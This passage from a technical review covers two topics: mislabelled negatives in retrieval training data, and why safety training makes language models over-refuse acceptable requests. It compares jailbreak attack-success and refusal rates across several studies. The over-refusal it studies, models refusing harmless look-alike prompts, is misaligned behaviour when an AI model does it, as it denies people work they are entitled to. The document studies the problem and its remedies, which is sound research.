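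ANCE, another system from 2020, finds negatives with the model it is training. It periodically re-embeds the whole collection with a recent version of the model and takes unlabelled passages from the top of the new ranking. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares these approaches on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from Bing's search logs. Each question scores 1 if the top result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result is second, and so on down to tenth place. The average score (mean reciprocal rank), multiplied by 100, was 26.1 with negatives from the same batch, 29.9 with BM25 negatives added, and 33.0 with ANCE.

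In the MS MARCO dataset, an average of only 1.1 passages per question are labelled relevant. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) took 100 questions and manually checked top-ranked passages that were not labelled relevant. They found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. One question asked for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon. The labelled passage named the Thompson test, and so did the top-ranked unlabelled passage, which ordinary hard-negative mining would have used as a negative.

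To filter out such passages, they trained a cross-encoder, a model that reads a question and a passage together. It judges relevance more accurately than comparing two separate embeddings, but is too slow to run on the whole collection for every search. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder scored its relevance below 0.1. The results on MS MARCO were:

| Negatives | Mean reciprocal rank (× 100) |
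|---|---|
| Random, from the batch on one processor | 32.4 |
| Random, from the batches on all processors | 33.3 |
| Hard, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| Hard, filtered | 36.4 |

Compared with the larger random set, unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score by more than seven points, while filtered ones raised it by three. The filter worked even though the cross-encoder behind it was trained on unfiltered negatives from the top 1,000 passages for each question. Mislabelled passages are probably rarer that far down the ranking, which may be why the cross-encoder could still learn to recognise them.

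ANCE had improved on random negatives without any such filter. The two systems differ in their pretrained models and training settings, so we can't tell why from their scores. How far down the ranking they looked for negatives may matter. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with another embedding model in which negatives from ranks 30 to 100 worked better than negatives from the whole top 100.

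The share of mislabelled negatives also varies between collections. For one MS MARCO query with unusually complete labels, *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) reports that 45 of ANCE's top 50 results were relevant. *Learning video retrieval models with relevance-aware online mining* (2022) reports that more than half of the hard negatives from a set of kitchen videos were at least partly relevant to the query, and 13% were fully relevant. In a more general set of videos, about 85% of the hard negatives were completely irrelevant.

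Unfiltered mining still causes problems in recent work. For *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) mined hard negatives for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages. They trained one model on random negatives and another on the four highest-ranked candidates for each question. On the English part of MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, the first model scored 37.2 and the second 23.8. Filtering narrowed the gap, but random negatives remained better overall. Mislabelling may not be the only cause, since a model trained only on hard negatives also sees few of the ordinary irrelevant passages that make up most of a collection. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) reports that models trained only on hard negatives could not beat models trained on random ones.

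### Better filters and corrected labels

A simple filter is to reject any candidate whose similarity to the query exceeds a fixed limit. But similarity scores vary between queries. With a limit of 0.7, a candidate that scores 0.65 would pass even if the labelled positive scored only 0.5. Moreira and colleagues therefore set the limit relative to the positive, either subtracting a fixed margin from its score or taking a percentage of it. Their best setting kept a candidate only if:

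score(candidate) < 0.95 × score(positive)

The limit is 95% of the positive's score, so it is 0.76 when the positive scores 0.8 and 0.475 when it scores 0.5. The resulting model ranked first on the main public leaderboard for text retrieval in July 2024. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a more recent system that searches images of pages, uses the same rule. The best percentage may depend on the data, since it was 90% in the experiments of *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025).

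The rule assumes that mislabelled negatives score higher than genuine ones, so it will drop some useful hard negatives and keep mislabelled passages that score low. A more accurate judge can reduce both errors. In *Reason to Contrast* (2026), which covers searches involving images and text, replacing embedding similarity with a stronger relevance judge reduced the share of mislabelled negatives and raised the average score from 74.0 to 74.7.

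Language models can check each passage and correct its label. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to look for relevant passages among the negatives in seven training datasets. The larger GPT-4o then rechecked the examples that GPT-4o mini had flagged. By their counts, 326,301 of the 485,823 training examples in MS MARCO (67%) had at least one mislabelled negative, although their text gives 56%.

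Thakur's figure is the share of questions with at least one mislabelled passage among about 25 negatives, so it is not comparable to the 70% in RocketQA, which is a share of top-ranked passages. Across the datasets, 58% of the affected questions had exactly one mislabelled passage and another 19% had two, so most of the negatives were correct even though most of the questions had at least one that was mislabelled.

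Thakur and colleagues tried three ways of using these judgements: discarding the whole training example, dropping only the mislabelled negatives, and relabelling those negatives as positives. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, combine dropping and relabelling. They have Qwen3-32B, an open language model, copy out the part of each passage that answers the question, if there is one, and then rank these answers. They relabel a negative as a positive if its answer ranks above the labelled positive's, and drop it if its answer ranks lower, because it may be partly relevant. Passages without an answer stay as negatives.

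Both teams trained the same small retriever, E5-base, and tested it on 16 datasets from BEIR, a standard search benchmark. Seven of the datasets came from collections the retriever had not trained on. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment | All 16 datasets | 7 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
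| No correction | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Discard the whole example (Thakur) | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Drop mislabelled negatives (Thakur) | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| 95% threshold (tested by Choi) | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel as positives (Thakur) | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Relabel some and drop others (Choi) | 0.521 | 0.446 |

Choi and colleagues also report an average of 0.511 for relabelling alone. But all 16 scores in that average match, to three decimal places, the scores Thakur and colleagues reported for dropping the negatives that GPT-4o mini flagged. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits the result. On a larger retriever, Choi and colleagues report 0.546 with no correction, 0.547 with dropping, 0.551 with relabelling and 0.554 with both.

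### Discarding, relabelling and down-weighting

Discarding whole examples did slightly worse than leaving the errors in, probably because it removed about two thirds of MS MARCO. Dropping only the mislabelled negatives keeps the question and its other passages. Relabelling also gives the model new positives, which may be why it helped more, especially on unseen collections. In Thakur's experiment, relabelling raised the score on Robust04, a set of news articles, from 0.442 to 0.497, but lowered it on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, from 0.391 to 0.367. Retraining the models could also change differences of a few thousandths in the averages.

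Relabelling depends heavily on the judge, since a wrong correction turns a good negative into a bad positive. When Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge instead of Qwen3-32B, the average score fell to 0.501, lower than with no correction. Of the ten negatives for each question, the smaller judge relabelled an average of 3.1 and dropped 3.9, while the larger one relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. The smaller judge was probably finding answers in passages that had none.

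Down-weighting avoids a final decision about each passage. Kim (2025), in *RRRA*, trains a small extra network to estimate how likely each negative is to be mislabelled. Passages then get a sampling score:

sampling score = hardness × (1 − estimated chance of mislabelling)^γ

A higher γ down-weights suspicious passages more strongly. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, down-weighting put a correct passage first for 63.3% of questions, compared with 59.7% for SimANS, an earlier method that avoids negatives with extreme scores, and 54.8% for ANCE. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the advantage over SimANS was only 0.2 points. These experiments used different measures and training data from the BEIR comparison, so they don't show whether down-weighting is better than relabelling.

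Another option is to replace yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a stronger model, called the teacher. Yuksel, Rau and Kamps (2025), in *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation*, train a retriever to match the teacher's margin, which is the difference between its scores for the positive and the negative:

loss = (retriever's margin − teacher's margin)²

If a "negative" answers the question as well as the positive does, the teacher's margin is close to zero, and the retriever learns to score the two passages about equally. A wrong label therefore does little damage if the teacher is right. This allowed Yuksel and colleagues to select new hard negatives every 30,000 steps, even though these were more relevant to the questions than the originals. The average score on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 46.4 to 47.7. Graded scores also gave Dinzinger and colleagues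 their best results in most languages other than English, but performance in English fell.

### Why harm labels are harder to repair

An error in retrieval data is usually a missing label. Nobody had marked the second passage about the Thompson test as relevant, but anyone who reads it can see that it answers the question. Most of the remedies above rely on a better judge to supply the missing label.

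Even for relevance, the judges agree only partly with humans. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 670 pairs of questions and negatives. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. Choi and colleagues got 0.37 for Qwen3-32B on 500 pairs. Some questions, such as one about the meaning of "yin and yang", were also too vague to have a clear set of wrong answers. Thakur and colleagues excluded a question altogether when GPT-4o flagged more than seven of its negatives.

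Borderline cases may have no agreed harm label, because the policy can be vague or contested. A stronger judge can apply a clear policy more consistently, but where the policy leaves a question open, relabelling would impose the judge's own view. A similarity threshold would also be a poor fit, because it would remove borderline negatives, which resemble acceptable requests by definition and are the cases developers most want to include.

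Refusal data can contain labelling errors, and choosing difficult examples can concentrate them. This may have happened in OR-Bench, where an estimated 1.8% of prompts in the full set are toxic. Its harder subset was chosen by refusals, and models are more likely to refuse a toxic prompt than a safe one, so the subset probably has a higher toxic share unless a later check removed those prompts.

The same thing would happen if developers selected the harmful training prompts that a model answers most often. An acceptable request mislabelled as harmful would rank at the top of the list, because the model would correctly answer it nearly every time. Gupta and colleagues' method is less prone to this error because it gives a hardness score of zero to a mislabelled prompt that draws only harmless answers.

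## Why does refusal spread from harmful requests to acceptable ones?

Refusal can spread to acceptable requests even when every label in the training data is correct. A model that learns to refuse to help a burglar open a filing cabinet may also start refusing someone who has lost the key to their own. Researchers have traced this to overlapping gradients, to the harmless wording inside harmful prompts, and to the stock phrases in written refusals. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

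### Shared gradients

Every prompt passes through the same weights, so a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to others. Suppose the model trains on a harmful prompt x with the refusal y. The step moves the weights in the direction that raises log p(y | x) fastest, which is its gradient. For a small step with learning rate η, the effect on another prompt x′ is roughly:

change in log p(y | x′) ≈ η × [gradient of log p(y | x)] · [gradient of log p(y | x′)]

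The dot product of two prompts' gradients is large when the same weight changes make refusal more likely on both, and close to zero when refusal depends on different weights for each. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this relation to explain over-refusal. If harmful prompts and acceptable look-alikes have similar gradients, training the model to refuse the harmful ones will also make it refuse the look-alikes more often.

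Lu and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to respond safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues also tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal openings. In all three models, this probability rose and fell together for a question about "terminating" disliked people and one about eliminating jobs at a company. In the smallest model, it reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form, during the early and middle parts of training.

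They measured the overlap by estimating a kernel, which multiplies the gradients of the model's raw scores on two prompts. They looked only at the first token of the response because it largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal. With 25 prompts of each kind, the kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes was large and hardly changed during ordinary safety training, so the training did little to separate them.

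However, the reported figure is the kernel's overall size, which has no sign, so it can't show whether a training step on one prompt makes refusal of the other more or less likely. The kernel was also larger between look-alikes and ordinary prompts than between ordinary prompts, so helpful answers should carry over to look-alikes too.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the direction of the effect. For each of 200 held-out look-alikes, they defined a margin:

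margin = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

They then calculated how a step on 200 harmful prompts would change it. In Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 chat models, 70% to 84% of the look-alikes met a condition that guarantees a rise if the step is small enough. The share varied with the model and the stage of training. The predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37 with the changes after a real step, so the calculation accounts for only part of the effect.

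Chen and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts' gradients point in similar directions. Ten directions accounted for 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient. This creates a problem for training on look-alikes with helpful answers, because for 70% to 76% of held-out look-alikes, the part of the helpful answer's gradient along those ten directions would raise the probability of a refusal more than the probability of the helpful answer.

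Removing that part from each look-alike's gradient raised the share of safe prompts that Llama-2-7B answered on the hard subset of OR-Bench from 66% to 72%, with little change in safety. Halving the weight on harmful examples raised that share only to 69% and reduced safe responses to the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench from 96% to 86%.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

If overlapping gradients cause the problem, reducing the overlap before safety training should help. Lu and colleagues add a contrastive stage before the usual safety training, which takes less than a minute and uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. It pulls the hidden states of prompts of the same kind together at a middle layer and pushes the two kinds apart, giving more weight to pairs that are hard to separate. The later layers stay frozen during this stage.

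They compared this with safety training alone, and with safety training that included the XSTest look-alikes as ordinary examples. The table gives the share of look-alikes answered on XSTest, the average share answered on four other tests (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest), and the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Model | Training | XSTest | Four other tests | Safe on harmful prompts |
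|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety training only | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| | With look-alikes added | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| | With contrastive stage | 98% | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 66% | 72% | 95% |
| | With look-alikes added | 74% | 78% | 95% |
| | With contrastive stage | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| | With look-alikes added | 84% | 82% | 91% |
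| | With contrastive stage | 93% | 92% | 91% |

The XSTest results overstate the benefit of the contrastive stage because it trains on the same 250 prompts that the test uses. On the other four tests, which are fairer, it still beats adding the look-alikes as ordinary examples by about ten points. It also reduces general ability somewhat. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

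The evidence for why it works is weaker. Lu and colleagues report that the kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes shrank after the contrastive stage, but they measured this on XSTest prompts too. They also try to prove that pushing hidden states apart must shrink the kernel, but they infer A ≤ C from A ≤ B and B ≥ C, which doesn't follow. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on the measurements.

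When Chen and colleagues tried the contrastive method on four other models, it did little better than plain fine-tuning on a mixture that included look-alikes. The average share of look-alikes answered across five tests rose by 1.5 points on Gemma-7B and 0.9 on Llama-2-7B, but fell by 2.5 on Llama-2-13B and 0.7 on Qwen3-8B. Safety was lower on all four. These models had learned to refuse before the experiment, whereas Lu and colleagues started from base models, which may explain some of the difference. It may be harder to separate harmful prompts from look-alikes once refusal has spread from one to the other.

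### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

Xue and colleagues argue that look-alikes share the harmless parts of harmful prompts, which the gradient relation doesn't identify. One of their example prompts is a request for help making a fake testimonial video with actors who pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the refusal follows the whole prompt, so the model can also learn to associate refusal with making a video, endorsing a product, or the words "Can you help me". They call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

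To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o sanitise each training prompt, as with the filing cabinet request, and checked that it would answer the sanitised version. They then tested two models on the sanitised prompts and their three rewrites. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3 that rarely refused anything beforehand. The other was Llama 2, which they trained on refusals that begin with a few compliant words, so that it would learn to stop after starting to comply. The table shows how often each model refused. "Mixed" training puts a weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on helpful answers.

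| Prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 3, mixed | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, refusals only | Llama 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 (reworded) | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 (one detail dropped) | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 (most distant) | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 61.9% | 31.7% |

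With mixed training, refusal becomes less common the further prompts are from the training data, as the trigger explanation implies. Llama 2 already refused the closer prompts more often before training, but training also increased refusal more for them, by 45 points compared with 29 for the most distant prompts. After training only on refusals, Llama 3 refused nearly everything, so distance made little difference.

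Refusal also spread to prompts that keep little of the original request. Even after mixed training, Llama 3 refused 45% of these level 3 prompts.

Xue and colleagues then looked at acceptable requests from outside the training data. The requests that Llama 2 refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did. This is a correlation, and the refused requests might also have resembled the harmful prompts in other ways.

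### Matching the acceptable examples to the harmful ones

If harmless cues cause refusal, examples that pair the same cues with helpful answers should undo it. For the acceptable side of the training data, Xue and colleagues compared 248 sanitised prompts, paired with helpful answers, against about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca. They ran the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, with the Llama 2 method above, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to a fixed rule about harmful responses.

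The table shows average refusal over five sets of acceptable prompts and average attack success over three sets of harmful ones. The acceptable sets include general dialogue, school mathematics and database queries, as well as prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and method | Acceptable examples | Refusal of acceptable prompts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Before training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
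| | 22,000 generic | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Before training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| | 22,000 generic | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| | 248 matched | 28.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, refusals after a compliant opening | Before training | 13.8% | 48.7% |
| | 22,000 generic | 57.3% | 7.2% |
| | 248 matched | 22.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Before training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
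| | 22,000 generic | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| | 248 matched | 16.2% | 13.3% |

The matched examples caused much less over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the data. Xue and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning on these examples reduced refusal "below the baseline level", but their own figures don't support this. With ordinary fine-tuning, matched training didn't lower refusal on any of the five sets. It did lower refusal on one set for Llama 2 and on one with reinforcement learning.

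They also describe the loss of safety as slight, but attacks succeeded more often with matched examples than with generic ones in all 12 comparisons. On one test with reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. Training on matched examples is still far safer than no safety training, but it reduces over-refusal partly by making the model less likely to refuse in general.

After training with the generic examples, Llama 3 also refused a surprisingly high 96% of school mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues trained on a similar mixture of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and their models still answered most look-alikes, which should be harder to distinguish from harmful requests than mathematics problems are. Something else in the Llama 3 training setup may have made the generic baseline unusually weak, which would exaggerate the advantage of matching.

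Keyword scoring counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and as an answer otherwise. A lecture with no such phrase would therefore count as helpful on an acceptable prompt and as a successful attack on a harmful one, even if it contained no usable information.

Another experiment replaced the matched examples with their more distant rewrites. Refusal of general dialogue prompts rose from 21% with the original matched examples to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, while attack success on one test fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. Generic examples gave 57% refusal, so most of the matched examples' advantage disappeared at level 2, where the rewrites dropped a single detail. This is a large loss for such similar prompts, and it suggests that the model's cues are closely tied to particular wording.

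### Stock refusal sentences

Most refusals in safety data begin in much the same way, so a model can learn to predict that opening from surface cues in the prompt. Kim and Kim divide a typical refusal into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They suspected that the statement encourages the model to rely on surface cues, because the same few words follow many different harmful prompts.

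They tested this by changing only the responses in the 256 safety examples. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote the responses into versions with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. They trained four base models on each version and used a language model to judge the trained models' responses. Partly evasive answers to look-alikes counted as refusals. The table shows the share of look-alikes answered across XSTest and OKTest.

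| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 52% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 47% | 71% |

Training on rationales alone raised the share of acceptable requests answered by 20 to 25 points compared with the usual combination. The models still declined nearly all harmful requests, explaining the danger instead of apologising. They complied with 0% to 6% of prompts on two tests of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 3% for the combination. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, neither exceeded 3%. Average compliance was about the same on four other safety tests, which included jailbreaks.

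Length doesn't explain the difference. Cutting each rationale to its first sentence made it about as long as a refusal statement but kept most of the benefit. The order of the results stayed the same with up to 2,048 safety examples and with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Rationales worked better when they gave a specific reason. Llama-3.1-8B answered 75% of look-alikes when the rationale gave a reason such as counterfeiting money being illegal, and 63% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". A specific rationale links the response to what made the request harmful, whereas a generic one could follow almost any harmful prompt.

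The repetition of refusal phrases may matter more than their wording. When "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusal, was added to the start of every rationale, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45% of look-alikes, down from 65%. It answered 55% when the rationales were kept but the usual refusal statements were replaced with 15 differently worded ones. A fixed opening probably makes the start of the response a simple choice between the safety phrase and an ordinary answer, which a few surface cues can decide.

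Kim and Kim also tried to attach refusal to particular words. They added the refusal statement only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 responses, and used rationales alone for the rest. The model then answered fewer of the acceptable prompts containing that word. The share answered fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", from 80% to 70% for "drug", and from 82% to 76% for "kill".

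The largest drop was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but most of it was not specific to that word, since the share also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to any of the other four words. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so the six-point fall for "kill" is a difference of three prompts.

### How the explanations fit together

A simplified model shows how prompts and responses both contribute to shared gradients. In the final linear layer of a language model, the dot product for the first token is:

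dot product = (h · h′) × (e · e′)

Here h and h′ are the hidden states of the two prompts, and e and e′ are the differences between the target token and the model's predicted probabilities. Refusal triggers increase the first factor, because prompts with the same harmless content have similar hidden states. Stock openings increase the second, because every harmful prompt pushes the model towards the same token.

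Chen and colleagues found evidence for both factors in Llama-2-7B. The ten main directions accounted for 29% of the gradients' squared length for harmless prompts with helpful answers, 57% for the same prompts with refusals, and 78% for harmful prompts with those same refusals. Repeated refusal text therefore explains much of the concentration, but not all.

Refusal also spreads without any training, so gradients can't be the whole explanation. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations, including two about safety, in the prompt of the base Llama-3.1-8B model. The model answered 83% of look-alikes when the safety examples used rationales alone, and 59% when they also used refusal statements. Its weights didn't change, so it must have picked up the pattern from the examples in the prompt.

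### What this implies for borderline negatives

Borderline negatives share more harmless content with acceptable requests than blatant ones do, so refusal should spread further from them. The linear classifier from earlier makes the size of the effect easier to see. A training step on a harmful request raises the refusal score of another request by:

η × (1 − p) × (number of features they share)

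where p is the model's current probability of refusing the harmful request. Suppose every request has eight features. A blatant negative shares two with an acceptable look-alike, and a borderline negative shares six.

| Training example | p | Rise in its own score | Rise in the look-alike's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant negative | 0.99 | 0.08η | 0.02η |
| Borderline negative | 0.6 | 3.2η | 2.4η |

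The borderline negative has a larger effect on the look-alike partly because the model is less sure about it. But the effect on the look-alike also grows relative to the intended effect, from a quarter of its size to three quarters. Taking fewer or smaller training steps wouldn't change this ratio.

Training the model to answer the look-alike would reverse the spread, but it would also lower the borderline negative's score through the same six features. This may be why matched examples raised attack success in Xue and colleagues' experiments. If training alternates between the two requests, its effects on the shared features tend to cancel, leaving changes in the features that differ, such as whether the person has permission. Consistent with this, López-Ávila and colleagues found that adding the acceptable halves of their boundary pairs sharply reduced refusal of look-alikes while refusal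 of the target requests stayed high.

The explanation based on stock sentences gives a less certain prediction. Blatant negatives contain words such as "kill" and "steal", which can become cues for refusing harmless prompts that use the same words. The borderline request to read one's appraisals contains no such word. Training on more requests like it might reduce refusal of questions about killing a Python process, but increase refusal of ordinary questions about managers and locked cabinets. Scores on a test such as XSTest, which relies heavily on alarming vocabulary, could then improve while over-refusal got worse on other prompts. Specific rationales should limit this over-refusal because they identify the secrecy as the problem.

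None of these studies tests the prediction directly. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues varied how close the harmful training prompts were to acceptable ones. Xue and colleagues varied this distance only for the acceptable prompts, and Kim and Kim varied only the responses. A direct test would replace blatant negatives with borderline ones while keeping the acceptable examples and the form of the refusals fixed. The nearest existing experiment, by Gupta and colleagues, compared difficult harmful prompts with randomly chosen ones, both with and without acceptable prompts in the training data. But a prompt can be difficult for the model without being borderline.

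## Do harder harmful requests produce better refusal than easier ones?

Easy harmful requests can teach a model a good deal about responding safely. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, which paired harmful instructions with safe responses. Many of the harmful instructions were blatant, such as asking for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. Without the safety examples, the model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 made its responses much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, however, the model treated more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts as dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't test jailbreaks.

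Chat models now usually have this kind of training, and attackers disguise their requests to get around it. Gupta and colleagues asked whether further training works better when it uses the disguised requests that a model fails on most often.

### Measuring hardness by how often the model fails

Gupta and colleagues call the share of harmful answers among a prompt's 64 samples its harmful rate, r. They measured it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained only on prompts with a rate above 0 and below 1, which they call the eligible pool, because a prompt with a rate of 1 has no harmless answer to learn from. The pool has about 2,400 prompts for each model. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's own harmless answers at random and trained the model to reproduce it.

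Training on the model's own answers largely avoids unfamiliar phrasing. Averaged over the harmless answers the model might give, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of −log(1 − r), where r is the probability of a harmful answer. If r is the logistic function of a score s, the derivative of −log(1 − r) with respect to s is r. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to s is therefore 32 times as large for a prompt with 32 harmful answers in 64 as for a prompt with one.

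The spread of harmful rates in the 8B pool gives a rough idea of how much selection could matter. The rate averages about 38% in the harder half and 21% in the whole pool, so the harder half accounts for about 90% of the total push. Across all 5,000 prompts, including those the model never failed on, the average is about 10%.

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model:

| Training set | Harmful prompts | Acceptable prompts |
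|---|---|---|
| Hard | Harder half of the pool, hardest first | None |
| Random | Random half of the pool | None |
| Control | None | Ordinary prompts |
| Hard-Mixed | Same as Hard | An equal number written like jailbreaks |
| Random-Mixed | Same as Random | Same as Hard-Mixed |

The Hard set has 1,194 prompts for the 8B model and 1,244 for the 3B model. The control set has the same number of ordinary prompts, with the model's own answers, to show what fine-tuning does without harmful prompts. A longer control run used twice as many ordinary prompts for comparison with the mixed sets.

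### Training on harmful prompts alone

The table shows results on held-out prompts from WildJailbreak and from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to develop the WildGuard classifier. "Look-alikes" are acceptable prompts written like jailbreaks.

| Model | Training set | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain acceptable prompts refused |
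|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Before training | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| | Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| | Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| | Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| | Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| | Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B | Before training | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
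| | Control | 11.8% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
| | Hard | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| | Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| | Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

When training included no acceptable prompts, choosing the hardest half of the harmful requests made little difference. On the 8B model, WildJailbreak attack success fell from 11.5% to 2.1% with Hard and 3.1% with Random. On the 3B model, Random did slightly better than Hard. Attack success was so low after either kind of training that selection could do little to lower it further.

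Over-refusal was severe in every case. The 8B model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's look-alikes rose from 22.4% to 83.8% after Hard and 78.6% after Random. It also refused about a third of plain acceptable prompts. The control raised refusal of look-alikes by ten points at most, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples.

The control also shows that fine-tuning without any harmful prompts can change attack success. On the 3B model, the control cut WildJailbreak attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, more than 40% of the reduction Hard produced. The longer control run ended at 15.7%, so the effect may be unstable. On ClearHarm, a test of clearly harmful requests, the control made both models less safe, while Hard reduced attack success almost to zero.

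Training on refusals alone causes this kind of over-refusal even when nobody selects the prompts for difficulty. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on refusals to translated harmful prompts. Within 10 to 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80% of acceptable Arabic prompts.

### Where hard selection starts to matter

Adding acceptable prompts greatly reduced over-refusal and revealed a difference between hard and random selection. On the 8B model, Hard-Mixed allowed 5.1% of WildJailbreak attacks and refused 49.0% of harmless look-alikes, while Random-Mixed allowed 7.9% and refused 30.0%. Hard selection therefore made the model refuse more attacks but also more look-alikes, and the 3B model showed the same pattern.

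Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier harmful prompts in the random half teach finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that harder prompts push the model more strongly towards refusal, while both mixed sets contain the same acceptable prompts.

The way they chose the acceptable prompts may have added to the imbalance. They sampled four answers to each candidate and kept the prompt if the model answered at least once. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall, but about 9% of the prompts drew four refusals, so they were dropped. These were the acceptable prompts where the model's responses most needed correcting, whereas nearly all the harmful prompts with that problem were kept. The model probably refused the remaining acceptable prompts only about 9% of the time. At the start of training, the average push towards answering would then be about 0.09, compared with a push towards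 refusal of 0.38 from the hard prompts or 0.21 from the random ones.

If the balance between the two sides is what matters, changing the proportions should have a similar effect to selecting hard prompts. Zbib and colleagues found such an effect in ALLaM, an Arabic model. When they raised the share of helpful examples from 70% to 95%, refusal of acceptable prompts fell from 28.1% to 17.7%, and refusal of harmful ones fell from 94.7% to 92.4%. Gupta and colleagues tried only equal numbers of harmful and acceptable prompts. Random-Mixed with fewer acceptable prompts might have matched Hard-Mixed on both errors, in which case hard selection would have no advantage of its own.

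The experiment also can't show how hard prompts compare with easy ones. Both the Hard and Random sets come from prompts that the model sometimes fails on, and about half of the Random set is from the harder half. No model was trained on the easier half alone, or on the prompts that never drew a harmful answer. The prompts are also ordered differently, since the Hard set starts with the hardest prompts and the Random set is shuffled.

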